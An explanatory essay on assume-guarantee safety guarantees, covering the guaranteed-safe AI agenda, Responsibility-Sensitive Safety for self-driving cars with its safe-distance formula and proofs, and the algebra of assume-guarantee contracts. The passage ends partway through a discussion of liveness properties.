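# Assume-guarantee safety constraints for general AI: can guarantees be conditioned on how other agents behave?

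## Why can a safety guarantee not cover whatever other agents might do?

An assume-guarantee safety constraint is a promise that a system will not cause a stated kind of harm as long as everything around it stays within stated limits. Everything around the system, including people and other AI systems, is its *environment*. The limits are the *assumption*, and what the system provably does while they hold is the *guarantee*. In 2017, Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, published a promise of this form for self-driving cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a car will not cause a collision if other road users stay within certain limits.

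For AI in general, the demand for provable promises comes largely from a research agenda called guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because they thought testing was too weak. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. They define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components together produce. One of their examples, an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, shows what each component does.

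- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. For the translator, it states which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Here, the Rust program must behave as the C program did and must be free of certain classes of security flaw.
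- The *verifier* is the procedure that produces a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. For the translator it could be a proof checker that accepts the Rust code only with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

In the formal version, a *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen and done. The specification assigns every pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or bounds that score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

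A safety proof holds only relative to the world model, so if an attacker does something the model rules out, the proof remains correct but the program may still be compromised. This used to be a secondary worry because proofs took so much work to produce, but they are quickly getting easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds a programme based on the guaranteed-safe approach, has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. In the programme's restated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its director, Ammann, expects that as verification grows in scale, people will have to take only the specifications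 and the assumptions around them on trust. Some of those assumptions concern hardware or physics, but the more difficult ones concern other agents.

### The car in the middle lane

The simplest safety specification for a car, that it is never in a collision, cannot be guaranteed in traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, rejects it for this reason. The paper defines an action as *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car on a highway with other cars on every side has no absolutely safe action. If it brakes, the car behind may run into it. If it changes lane, it hits a car beside it, and if it holds its course, one of the other cars may swerve into it.

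Could the designers forbid the car to get into such a position? Every highway with more than two lanes produces it, so the ban would amount, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put it, to "staying in the parking lot". (Strictly, even that is not enough, since people drive into parked cars.)

A system cannot guarantee a specification that someone else can violate alone, even with better sensors or a cleverer planner. A specification that covers only the system's own outputs avoids this problem. For example, a computer can, in principle, refuse to admit anyone without the right credentials, whatever users try. But it cannot guarantee that nobody will ever leak its files, because a person with the right credentials can copy them out. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give. The top rank has no world model, only a specification that holds in every possible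 world. They think designers might reach this standard for a system's sensors, but not for its dealings with people.

A weaker guarantee would promise only that collisions will be very rare, but even this is hard to establish by test driving. Human driving in the United States kills someone about once in a million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suppose that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one death in a billion hours, or about thirty billion miles of test driving at thirty miles an hour. Even a clean record of that length would be weak evidence of safety, because a car whose chance of an accident is *p* in each hour has at least an e⁻² chance, or about 13 per cent, of driving 1/*p* hours without one. The test would also have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

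The statistical promise has a further problem, which more miles of driving would not solve. A driving record is evidence of how safe a car is among the road users it met. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and that the earlier figures might then no longer hold. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred AI specialists, a car that has learned to drive safely among humans may also be unsafe among other self-driving cars. So the statistical promise, too, depends on an unstated assumption about the environment.

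### Changing the quantifier

The alternative is to write it down. Let π stand for a policy and φ for the safety specification. Let *e* stand for a strategy of the environment, meaning a complete rule for how everything outside the system responds to what the system does. A policy and an environment strategy together produce one history of events, run(π, *e*). The unconditional promise is then

∃π ∀*e*: run(π, *e*) satisfies φ

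or in words, *some policy is safe against every environment*. With "no collision" for φ, the car in the middle lane shows this to be false. The assume-guarantee promise is

∃π ∀*e* ∈ *A*: run(π, *e*) satisfies φ

or, *some policy is safe against every environment that satisfies A*. Only the range of *e* has changed. The policy still comes first in the formula, and this order is what gives the promise its remaining strength: a single policy has to cope with every member of *A* without knowing in advance which one it will meet.

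*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) also defines an assumption as a set of environment strategies, with two conditions. The set must not be empty, because if it were, there would be no history to check and every policy would achieve every goal. And if a designer describes the set by a formula, the environment must be able to satisfy that formula whatever the system does. "The robot will eventually press the button" does not qualify, because the robot may never press it.

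Computer scientists call a specification *realizable* if some system can satisfy it against every behaviour the assumption allows, and *unrealizable* if none can. "No collision", with no assumption about other drivers, is unrealizable. Aminof and colleagues use a theorem of the mathematician Donald Martin to show that, in games of the kind they study, an unrealizable specification always leaves the environment with one strategy that defeats every policy. An opponent therefore doesn't need to find a weakness specific to each policy. On the highway, the strategy is for the surrounding cars to close in.

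Adding an assumption can turn an unrealizable specification into a realizable one. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a small example that grew out of their work on hardware. A device receives two signals, *request* and *cancel*, and sends one, *grant*. It must obey two rules:

1. After every request, a grant follows at some later step.
2. After any step with a cancel or a grant in it, the next step has no grant.

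No device can obey both, because an environment that sends *cancel* forever rules out every grant. Assuming that *cancel* never comes would be enough, but a device built on that assumption could ignore the cancel signal, which presumably had some purpose. A milder assumption, that whenever a request arrives *cancel* is off at that step or some later one, is too weak. The environment can leave *cancel* off at the step of the request, wait for the device to grant it, send a second request in the same step as the grant, and then switch *cancel* on permanently. This satisfies the assumption, but the second request is never granted. Requiring *cancel* to be off at some step strictly *after* each request fixes the problem.

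In a device with three signals, the assumption that works and the one that fails differ by a single clock tick. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that in some cases there is no unique least demanding assumption that is sufficient, so someone has to choose which one to use.

Any policy that is safe against a large set of environments is safe against every smaller set inside it, so a larger *A* gives a stronger guarantee that is harder to meet. No policy can guarantee safety on the highway if *A* contains every environment, and a guarantee over an empty *A* promises nothing. RSS includes a limit on how hard the car in front may brake. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, real drivers will almost never exceed a very high limit, but the car must then stay far behind the one in front. Without a limit, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal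 traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the limit.

A specification can also be realizable without being what its designer intended. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, automatically generated robot controllers from formal specifications. Some realizable specifications yielded controllers that could enter a loop from which the robot could not reach its goal. They now check each controller separately before letting it run.

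### Choosing how people might behave

Guaranteed-safe AI needs an assumption of this kind wherever its world model includes people, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model often must include them. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection, and they remark that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. Instead of predicting what each person will do, they propose that the world model list a set of possible behaviours for each human, and that the verifier establish safety for every combination of behaviours the sets allow. The formal definition allows this, because a world model takes a state and an action and may return a set of probability distributions over what happens next.

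This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, and it is the second formula above, with *A* as the set of behaviours. Whoever chooses what goes into *A* decides what the guarantee assumes about other people, even if the choice looks like a technical modelling detail. Suppose the verifier is checking a household robot (another of their examples) against the specification that nobody in the home comes to harm. If *A* includes a resident pushing another down the stairs, no policy will pass. If *A* excludes that behaviour, some policy may pass, but the certificate won't cover homes where it happens. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model err on the side of including too much where this is feasible, but it can soon stop being feasible when the model includes people.

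They anticipate the complaint that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Part of their answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That seems to be the wrong test for models of other agents. A planner can succeed by predicting what people usually do and adjusting when they surprise it, whereas a guarantee over a set of behaviours covers unusual behaviour only if the set includes it.

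Their other answer is more persuasive. Every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They accept that the assumptions may sometimes fail, and offer a simple calculation for that case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9 per cent, and an ε of one in a thousand gives about 37 per cent. The proof does not supply ε. When the model describes people, ε includes the chance that somebody behaves in a way the model does not allow for, which depends on those people and can change once the system is among them.

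The *Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as providing a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives the example of a coach who promises a team's owners that it will win its match, assuming no player gets injured. This promise is weaker than the owners wanted, and its value to them depends on how often players get injured and what the coach plans to do when one is. A guarantee about an AI system that holds only while other agents behave as assumed is also weaker than an unconditional one, so we need to ask when it is still worth having.

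## How does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety make a guarantee provable?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) grew out of the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which requires anyone doing something that could harm others to take reasonable care. Courts decide what counts as reasonable one accident at a time, but the designers of a self-driving car need a numerical definition in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer RSS as one exact interpretation of the duty for drivers. Such an interpretation can also supply the assumption of a guarantee, because each driver may expect from the others the same care it owes them.

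Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to be a sound, useful and efficiently verifiable interpretation of the duty of care. A *sound* interpretation agrees with how people understand the duty. It should also be possible to prove that nobody would crash if everyone followed it. A *useful* interpretation lets the car drive nimbly enough to fit into traffic. A rule against any manoeuvre that makes another driver adjust would be careful but not useful, because the car could change lane only into a gap so long that nobody behind had to slow down, and it would soon block the road.

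*Efficiently verifiable* means that designers can prove that a car follows the rules. This is the hardest of the three to achieve, because a seemingly harmless action may set off a series of reactions by other people that ends much later in a crash that is the car's fault. Nobody can check every such series, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues looked for rules that a car can check moment by moment, and that rule out the later crash if the car always obeys them.

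They start from five pieces of common sense:

1. Don't run into someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, never as something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Most of the paper's final version (October 2018) turns these rules into inequalities. The first rule requires the least formalism, and the proofs for the others follow the same pattern.

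### The safe distance

Take a road with a single lane and two cars, one behind the other, neither of which ever reverses. The worst thing the front car can do is brake as hard as the assumption allows. The worst thing the rear car can do is go on accelerating until its response time is over, and only then start to brake. The *safe distance* is the gap that is just large enough for both to happen without a collision. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. Let ρ be the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the rate at which it then undertakes to brake, and *B* the hardest braking it assumes of the car in front. The safe distance is

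d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the method for logicians, gives plausible values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for the acceleration limit, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, a normal highway speed. The front car brakes and stops after 3.75 seconds, having travelled 56.25 metres. The rear car covers 9.09 metres during its response time, reaching 30.6 m/s, and then needs another 117.05 metres to stop. It travels about 126.1 metres in total, so it must start at least 69.9 metres behind the front car.

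This calculation compares only the two cars' final positions. Hasuo shows that the cars cannot touch on the way and still finish apart, provided that *b* is smaller than *B*. The rear car then always loses speed more slowly than the front car, so once it is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap may widen at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking. It is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, so if it is positive at both, it is positive throughout.

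The next table shows how the distance at 30 m/s changes when one value changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9 m |
| Front car may brake at any rate | 126.1 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 51.1 m |
| Rear car undertakes to brake at 7 m/s² | 19.7 m |
| Rear car needs a full second to respond | 102.8 m |

If the front car's braking is unlimited, the last term of the formula disappears and the safe distance grows by 56 metres. The extra distance protects the rear car if the one ahead stops instantly, perhaps by hitting a fallen tree, but it also reduces how many cars the road can carry. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept its safe distance at this speed, a lane would carry about 1,450 cars an hour with the 8 m/s² limit and about 830 without it.

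Even 69.9 metres is more than many drivers leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that people on highways commonly keep much less than 45 metres at 30 m/s. A designer who wants a shorter gap can assume that the car in front brakes more gently, but that assumption will be false more often. The designer can instead commit the self-driving car to braking harder. This is less comfortable for passengers, but it shortens the gap far more and requires no further assumption about the driver in front. The second option suits a self-driving car because it can usually react faster and brake more effectively than a human driver.

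The formula also differs from the rule many cars already use for automatic emergency braking, which is to brake when the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the difference in speed, falls below a second or two. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes a car doing 10 m/s behind one doing 9.99 m/s. A system set to act at two seconds would let the gap shrink to two centimetres before it braked. With the values above, RSS requires a gap of 10.9 metres, because it allows for the worst the front car might permissibly do next and not only for what it is doing now.

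### The proof

RSS calls a situation *dangerous* when the distance is less than the safe distance. A crash may still be far off, and when the situation first becomes dangerous, the rear car has just enough room to stop. From that moment it must follow its *proper response*. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. After that it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not start moving. The front car must brake no harder than *B*.

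Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that a rear car which always responds properly never hits the car in front, as long as the front car keeps within its limit. They construct a sequence of moments t₁, t₂, t₃, … such that the situation is not dangerous at any of them and no collision happens between consecutive moments.

The first moment, t₁, is when the rear car starts to drive. It has not hit anyone from behind while parked, and it may set off only if the distance is safe. Suppose the series has reached some moment tᵢ, when the distance is again safe. If it stays safe forever, the cars never collide, because they would first have to get too close. Otherwise, the rear car begins its proper response at the first moment the situation becomes dangerous. The safe distance was calculated for this manoeuvre, assuming the front car brakes as hard as allowed, so the cars cannot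 collide during the response.

If the manoeuvre ends with the distance safe again, tᵢ₊₁ is that moment. If it ends with the rear car at a standstill, the car must stay there until the distance is safe, and tᵢ₊₁ is the moment it moves off. Either way, the distance is safe at tᵢ₊₁, as it was at tᵢ, with no collision in between, so the same argument covers the next stretch of time.

The proof doesn't rely on predicting what the front driver will do. It also doesn't restrict how the rear car drives while the distance is safe, so a neural network that nobody understands could control the rear car's acceleration. Hasuo explains that this works because an RSS rule pairs a condition with a proper response, and the condition may use only quantities that the car can check now, such as present positions and speeds. If the condition holds, carrying out the response from this moment is safe. The car can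 therefore check the present situation instead of everything that might happen later, which removes the problem of actions that look harmless but have remote consequences.

### Several cars at once

A car in real traffic has duties towards many others at once, but in a single lane these duties cannot conflict. If a car with one vehicle ahead and another behind gets too close to the one ahead, its acceleration must be at most −4 m/s². For the sake of the one behind, its acceleration must be at least −8 m/s². Braking at any rate between 4 and 8 m/s² satisfies both. If other cars impose more upper limits on its acceleration, it can obey them all by obeying the lowest.

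Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a *star-shape* calculation, with the car at the centre of the star and a line running to each of the other cars. The car works out the constraint along each line separately and then applies the strictest, so a response that satisfies all of them always exists. This takes little computation, because the car does not have to consider the possible combinations of what the others might do. The proof is also simple, since an argument about two cars covers any number of them.

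This property is easily lost. Suppose the rules also required the front car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind, as a courteous driver might. A car with one car braking ahead of it and another approaching fast from behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once. To resolve the conflict, designers would have to consider all the vehicles together, which would take much more computation and a different kind of proof. A duty's place in RSS therefore depends on how it combines with the other duties as well as on whether it is reasonable in itself.

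Most of the remaining definitions extend the scheme to wider roads without losing this property. The lateral safe distance between cars side by side is large enough that a small gap remains even if both steer towards each other for the response time and then stop their sideways movement at a stated rate. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response then depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was following the other, the follower brakes. If they were alongside each other, each must stop moving towards the other, and a car already holding a straight course need do nothing more. A driver making a reckless cut-in is therefore obliged to stop the sideways movement.

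Where roads cross, the required responses could again contradict each other. A car where two routes overlap might have to keep straight along one route because of one neighbour, and stay in the middle of the other route, which bends away, because of a second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by giving some routes priority and having the car respond to the second neighbour by braking along its own route instead of steering. Despite having priority, a driver with a green light must stop for a car stuck in the middle of the junction after its light has turned red, if there is enough room to stop.

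The same pattern applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. If a person standing in a residential street takes half a second to respond, and speeds up and slows down at no more than 2 m/s², the formula gives them a safe distance of 50 centimetres. A car must always be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

Each car must do what the others assume it will do, so the proof for one car extends to a whole road. If every car complies, no two collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and prove it for roads whose lanes all run alongside one another. They write that the inductive proof is easily seen to hold for crossing routes too, but they do not spell it out.

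RSS needs a further argument to cover what a driver cannot see. A car following another at 30 m/s cannot tell whether the car in front is hiding a stationary vehicle. To be ready for one, it would have to stay 45 metres back even if it could brake at 10 m/s². RSS lets it assume that the car in front is itself keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead. But if the car in front has been driving too close and swerves at the last moment, its follower can hit the stationary vehicle, even though neither of the vehicles that collide broke a rule.

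If everyone complies, the problem does not arise. The proof is by induction on the distance between road users. If two road users are hidden from each other, there is a third between them. The third is closer to each of them than they are to each other and already responds properly to both, so the two also behave as though they could see each other. The printed proof considers only obstructions that are themselves road users. A separate rule for walls and parked vehicles limits how fast anyone may approach a blind spot.

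### What the proof takes for granted

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu et al., 2023) divides the claim that RSS cars are safe into a lemma, that no collision occurs if all vehicles comply with the rules, and an assumption, that they do comply. Only the lemma is proved mathematically. This makes the proof feasible because the inner workings of every vehicle, including the one seeking the guarantee, fall under the assumption.

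So the guarantee depends on more than assumptions about other people's driving. A car designed to follow the rules can still break them if its brakes fail or its software has a bug. Hasuo adds events that no traffic rule covers, such as a comet striking the car in front and stopping it at once. In *Vision Zero*, which applies RSS to cars with human drivers, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list hardware failure, sensing errors, software bugs and acts of God as remaining causes of accidents. They think it reasonable to assume that these would interfere in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations, but they base this on judgement and cite no data.

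Sensing matters most here because the formula uses the true positions and speeds of both cars. In the worked example, if the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the rear car will follow 3.8 metres too closely while its calculations show that it complies. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) noticed that the distance in an earlier version of RSS required each car to know every other car's exact speed at all times, and they rewrote the definition to use delayed observations.

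Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, using statistics. A manufacturer can test sensors, but not driving decisions, on recordings, because what a camera records depends very little on how the car will respond. They argue that if at least two independent systems detect every object, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support the target of one death in a billion hours. The guarantee for the complete car therefore combines a proof about its decisions with an estimate of how often it misperceives the road, and that estimate is reliable only to the extent that the sensors are independent.

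The proofs were a weak point at first. Roohi and colleagues pointed out that all of them were done by hand and some were only sketches. When they rewrote the basic definitions precisely, they found a few inconsistencies, including a definition of the moment when danger begins that could leave the moment undefined. They then looked at nine automatic verification tools and concluded that none could express the problem. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, argues that nobody could derive the rules' logical consequences or check their consistency because they were given as equations of motion. Neither paper refutes the single-lane result, which is short enough to check by hand. The doubts apply more to the complicated cases, where errors are harder to spot.

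### One scenario at a time

The most serious limitation is that, as Hasuo stresses, researchers have to write and prove a separate RSS rule for each driving scenario. The rule for following a car in a single lane, for example, does not apply to a junction. Hasuo does prove a theorem that a car never collides during a whole journey if, at every moment, either the condition of some proved rule holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition held. To use this theorem, designers need rules that together cover every scenario the car could meet, and the number of scenarios is huge.

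A gap in the list can be dangerous. Haydon and colleagues cite an experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator, in which an autopilot supervised by a published library of RSS rules behaved dangerously at an intersection. They attribute this to the library using what was essentially the single-lane rule there, which was correct but had been proved for a different situation.

Hasuo proposes using whatever rules exist inside a *simplex architecture*. An advanced controller, which may be a learned system too complex to verify, drives most of the time. A decision module monitors the RSS conditions, and when they are about to fail, it hands control to a simple *fallback* controller that keeps the car safe by carrying out the proper response. Designers then have to verify only the decision module and the fallback. In a scenario with no proved rule, the advanced controller keeps driving without any guarantee.

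Hasuo's group at Japan's National Institute of Informatics has since worked on making rules easier to derive. Their first complex case was an emergency stop, in which a car on a three-lane road with three other vehicles nearby has to stop at a given point on the hard shoulder. Ordinary RSS prevented collisions, but the other vehicles blocked the car's lane changes and it never reached the stopping point. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) therefore derives rules that guarantee the car will reach its goal as well as avoid collisions.

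Their method treats a manoeuvre as a computer program. A statement in their logic has the form

{A} α {B} : S

and means that if *A* is true when the program α starts, then α will finish with *B* true, and *S* will be true throughout. For a driving rule, *A* is the condition, α is the proper response, *B* is the goal and *S* is the absence of collisions. The advantage is that such statements can be chained. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how this works for the emergency stop. One splits the manoeuvre into stages and starts with the last, asking what must be true for the car to stop safely at the target from the shoulder lane. The answer becomes part of the goal of the stage before, and so on back to the present moment. In the finished rules the car may speed up to pass the others or brake to let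 them go by.

Guaranteeing that a car reaches its goal, such as the shoulder of the road, takes a stronger assumption than guaranteeing that it avoids a collision. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Automated Driving*, assume that other vehicles stay in their lanes and hold a constant speed, except when they brake to keep their own safe distance. Drivers often break this assumption. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) therefore has the car switch to plain collision avoidance when another vehicle changes speed. The car then loses its guarantee of reaching the shoulder but keeps its guarantee against a collision.

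Intersections were harder, because what one car must do depends on whether the other has already entered the area where their paths cross. Haydon and colleagues studied a car turning across the path of an oncoming one while both have a green light. They fixed the proper response in advance, stopping as quickly as possible, and had a program search for the condition under which this is safe. The search took a couple of minutes, with a few simple hints from the researchers. The result still depends on the other driver braking after seeing the turning car in the crossing area.

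They then ran 23,328 simulations, trying eight different accelerations of the oncoming car in each of 2,916 starting situations. The condition held in 2,296 of these situations, and none of them led to a collision, as expected, since the simulated cars followed the equations used in the proof. The other 620 situations show how often the condition is stricter than necessary. In 558 of them, at least one of the eight runs ended in a collision, so the remaining 62, or 10 per cent, were false alarms. The condition is therefore not much stricter than it has to be, at least for a single response and two cars. Accelerating out of the junction might be better in some of the 620 situations, but it would need a separate rule.

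Proving each rule now takes much less effort. According to the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), a complex scenario took a few weeks. A year later, the intersection program cut the search itself to minutes, though people still have to describe each scenario and choose the response. Researchers also continue to extend RSS to new settings. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving software that runs outside the vehicle. Hasuo argues that accumulating rules slowly is worthwhile because a proved rule stays proved, and any manufacturer can use it for decades by putting in its own values for braking and response time. If drivers change, the rule remains valid, but the values assumed for those drivers may become inaccurate.

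## When do promises between agents add up to a proof?

If every car on a road follows RSS, each car's designers have promised exactly what the other cars' designers assume. For RSS, these matching promises do make the whole road safe, but the same inference is not valid in general. If two agents each promise to behave well as long as the other does, both can misbehave without breaking their promises. The theory of *assume-guarantee contracts* explains when conditional promises together imply an unconditional one.

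The theory grew out of a way of specifying single programs that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the 1960s. In such a specification, if the program starts in a state that meets one condition, it ends in a state that meets another. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, extended the idea to processes that run side by side and exchange messages, and Cliff Jones did the same in 1983 for programs that share memory. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, gave a rule for reasoning about what such systems do when they run together. About 2008, Albert Benveniste and colleagues built a general version for machines such as cars and aircraft, partly so that a manufacturer could give each supplier a contract and know in advance that the finished parts would work together.

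### Contracts as sets of behaviours

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) starts from a set *B* of behaviours, each a complete history of everything that matters to the design. A property is a subset of *B*, such as all the histories without a collision. A component is also a subset of *B*, containing the histories that can happen when that component is present. If two components run together, only the histories that both allow can happen, so combining components means intersecting their sets.

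A contract is a pair of properties (*A*, *G*), the assumption and the guarantee. A component *M* implements the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

or in words, if every behaviour that *M* allows inside the assumption is also inside the guarantee. Outside *A*, the component may do anything.

Two contracts with the same assumption can therefore look different and demand the same thing, if their guarantees differ only outside *A*. To give each contract one standard form, theorists enlarge *G* by everything outside *A*:

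(A, G ∪ ¬A)

This is the *saturated* form. It has the same valid environments and components as the original, but the test is simpler because *M* implements the contract exactly when it is a subset of the saturated guarantee. It also makes explicit that every behaviour outside *A* counts as a success. Meeting a contract only because the assumption is false is called *vacuous satisfaction*, and it becomes a serious problem if the component can make the assumption false itself.

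One contract *refines* another if it assumes less and guarantees more. In saturated form, (*A*′, *G*′) refines (*A*, *G*) when *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*. For example, a promise not to hit a car that brakes at up to 8 m/s² refines a promise not to hit one that brakes at up to 6 m/s². A car built to the stricter contract can replace one built to the weaker contract anywhere, though at 30 m/s it has to keep about 19 metres further back.

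### Composing two promises

A front car and a rear car drive in a single lane. If we record only whether the front car stays within its braking limit and whether the rear car hits it, the set *B* has four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Front car | Rear car |
|---|---|---|
| a | brakes within the limit | stops in time |
| b | brakes within the limit | hits the front car |
| c | brakes too hard | stops in time |
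| d | brakes too hard | hits the front car |

Suppose the front car's contract is ({a, b, c, d}, {a, b}), which assumes nothing and guarantees braking within the limit. The rear car's contract assumes {a, b} and guarantees that it won't hit the front car, which is {a, c}. Saturation adds every behaviour outside the assumption, so the rear car's guarantee becomes {a, c, d} and forbids only b.

For two saturated contracts, the contract of the combined system is

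A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

The combined guarantee contains the behaviours that both contracts allow. The combined assumption requires the outside world to respect both original assumptions, except in behaviours that the two components together already rule out. Incer and colleagues derive this formula from a principle that Abadi and Lamport stated in *Composing Specifications* (1993): each component, together with whatever is outside the pair, must be an acceptable environment for the other. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin checked the algebra with the proof assistant Coq in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), so there is little reason to doubt the formula itself.

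For the two cars, the combined guarantee is {a, b} ∩ {a, c, d} = {a}. The combined assumption is the union of {a, b} and everything except a, so it contains all four behaviours. The pair therefore assumes nothing and guarantees a, the one good outcome. The pair doesn't need the rear car's assumption because the front car guarantees it.

### When each promise rests on the other

Now suppose the front driver makes a weaker promise, to brake within the limit as long as nobody hits the car from behind. This seems fair, since a driver who has just been hit may well stamp on the brake. The front car's assumption is now {a, c}, and its saturated guarantee is {a, b, d}.

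The combined guarantee becomes {a, b, d} ∩ {a, c, d} = {a, d}, which includes the crash, d. In d, the front car brakes too hard and the rear car hits it, and each driver can excuse their own lapse by pointing to the other's. The combined assumption is {a, b, c}, so the contract excludes the crash only by assuming it won't happen, and nobody outside the pair can ensure that.

Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe such mutual dependence as a known source of unsoundness, meaning it can lead to "proofs" of false statements. Some software does not allow it. For example, Pacti, a tool for calculating with contracts (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), will not combine two components if each makes an assumption about an input that the other supplies.

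Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove exactly when contracts of this plain kind add up. They divide a network of agents into groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever the first is capable of violating something the second assumes. The groups' contracts then secure the overall specification if and only if two conditions hold:

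1. Whatever an agent's own specification allows lies within what the other groups assume about it.
2. The arrows never form a cycle.

Any two cars that can each violate the other's assumptions form a cycle. Designers can remove a cycle by grouping all its cars and planning for them jointly, but this takes more computation and is hardly feasible for unrelated cars on a highway.

The other remedy is to take account of time, which the four behaviours leave out. In d, the front car brakes too hard and the rear car then hits it, say at steps 5 and 7. The promise "if nobody ever hits me, I will always brake within the limit" is true of this history because somebody did hit the car, even though the driver broke the limit before anything had gone wrong.

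Lamport's later note on *Composing Specifications* points out that no correct implementation could allow such behaviour. A system can't know that its environment will misbehave later, so it can't safely break its own promise first. In 1993 Abadi and Lamport dealt with this by keeping only the realizable part of each specification, but they came to regard that as a mistake. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) replaces it with a stricter kind of promise, in which the guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. So an agent's guarantee must hold at step 1 and, for every *n*:

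*if the assumption has held through step n, the guarantee holds through step n + 1*

Suppose two agents make promises of this kind, and each one's assumption is the other's guarantee. Both guarantees hold at step 1, because no condition applies there. If both have held through step *n*, then both assumptions have too, so both guarantees hold through step *n* + 1. By induction, neither ever fails. Put another way, no agent can be the first to break its promise, because every assumption has held until then. The argument works for any number of agents, and it also rules out two agents breaking their promises at once.

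In the example, nobody had hit the front car by step 4, so it had to stay within its limit at step 5. Behaviour d is therefore no longer compatible with both contracts.

The extra step has to be physically possible, meaning that an agent must be able to keep its promise for at least a moment after another agent breaks its own. A car that leaves a gap can do this, because it takes some time to reach the car ahead even if that car stops instantly. This is harder for more complicated promises. According to Kanno and colleagues, researchers have systematic ways to build suitable controllers only for restricted classes of specification.

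### Promises that something will eventually happen

The induction depends on every breach happening at a definite moment. This is true of promises that something bad will never happen, which computer scientists call *safety* properties. If a car breaks its braking limit, for example, there is a first instant when it does so. Promises that something good will eventually happen, called *liveness* properties, have no such moment of breach.

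Suppose two self-driving cars are at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each car's contract requires it to cross eventually if the other car eventually crosses, and each carries this out by waiting for the other to go first. Neither ever moves, so both assumptions are false and both cars satisfy their contracts.

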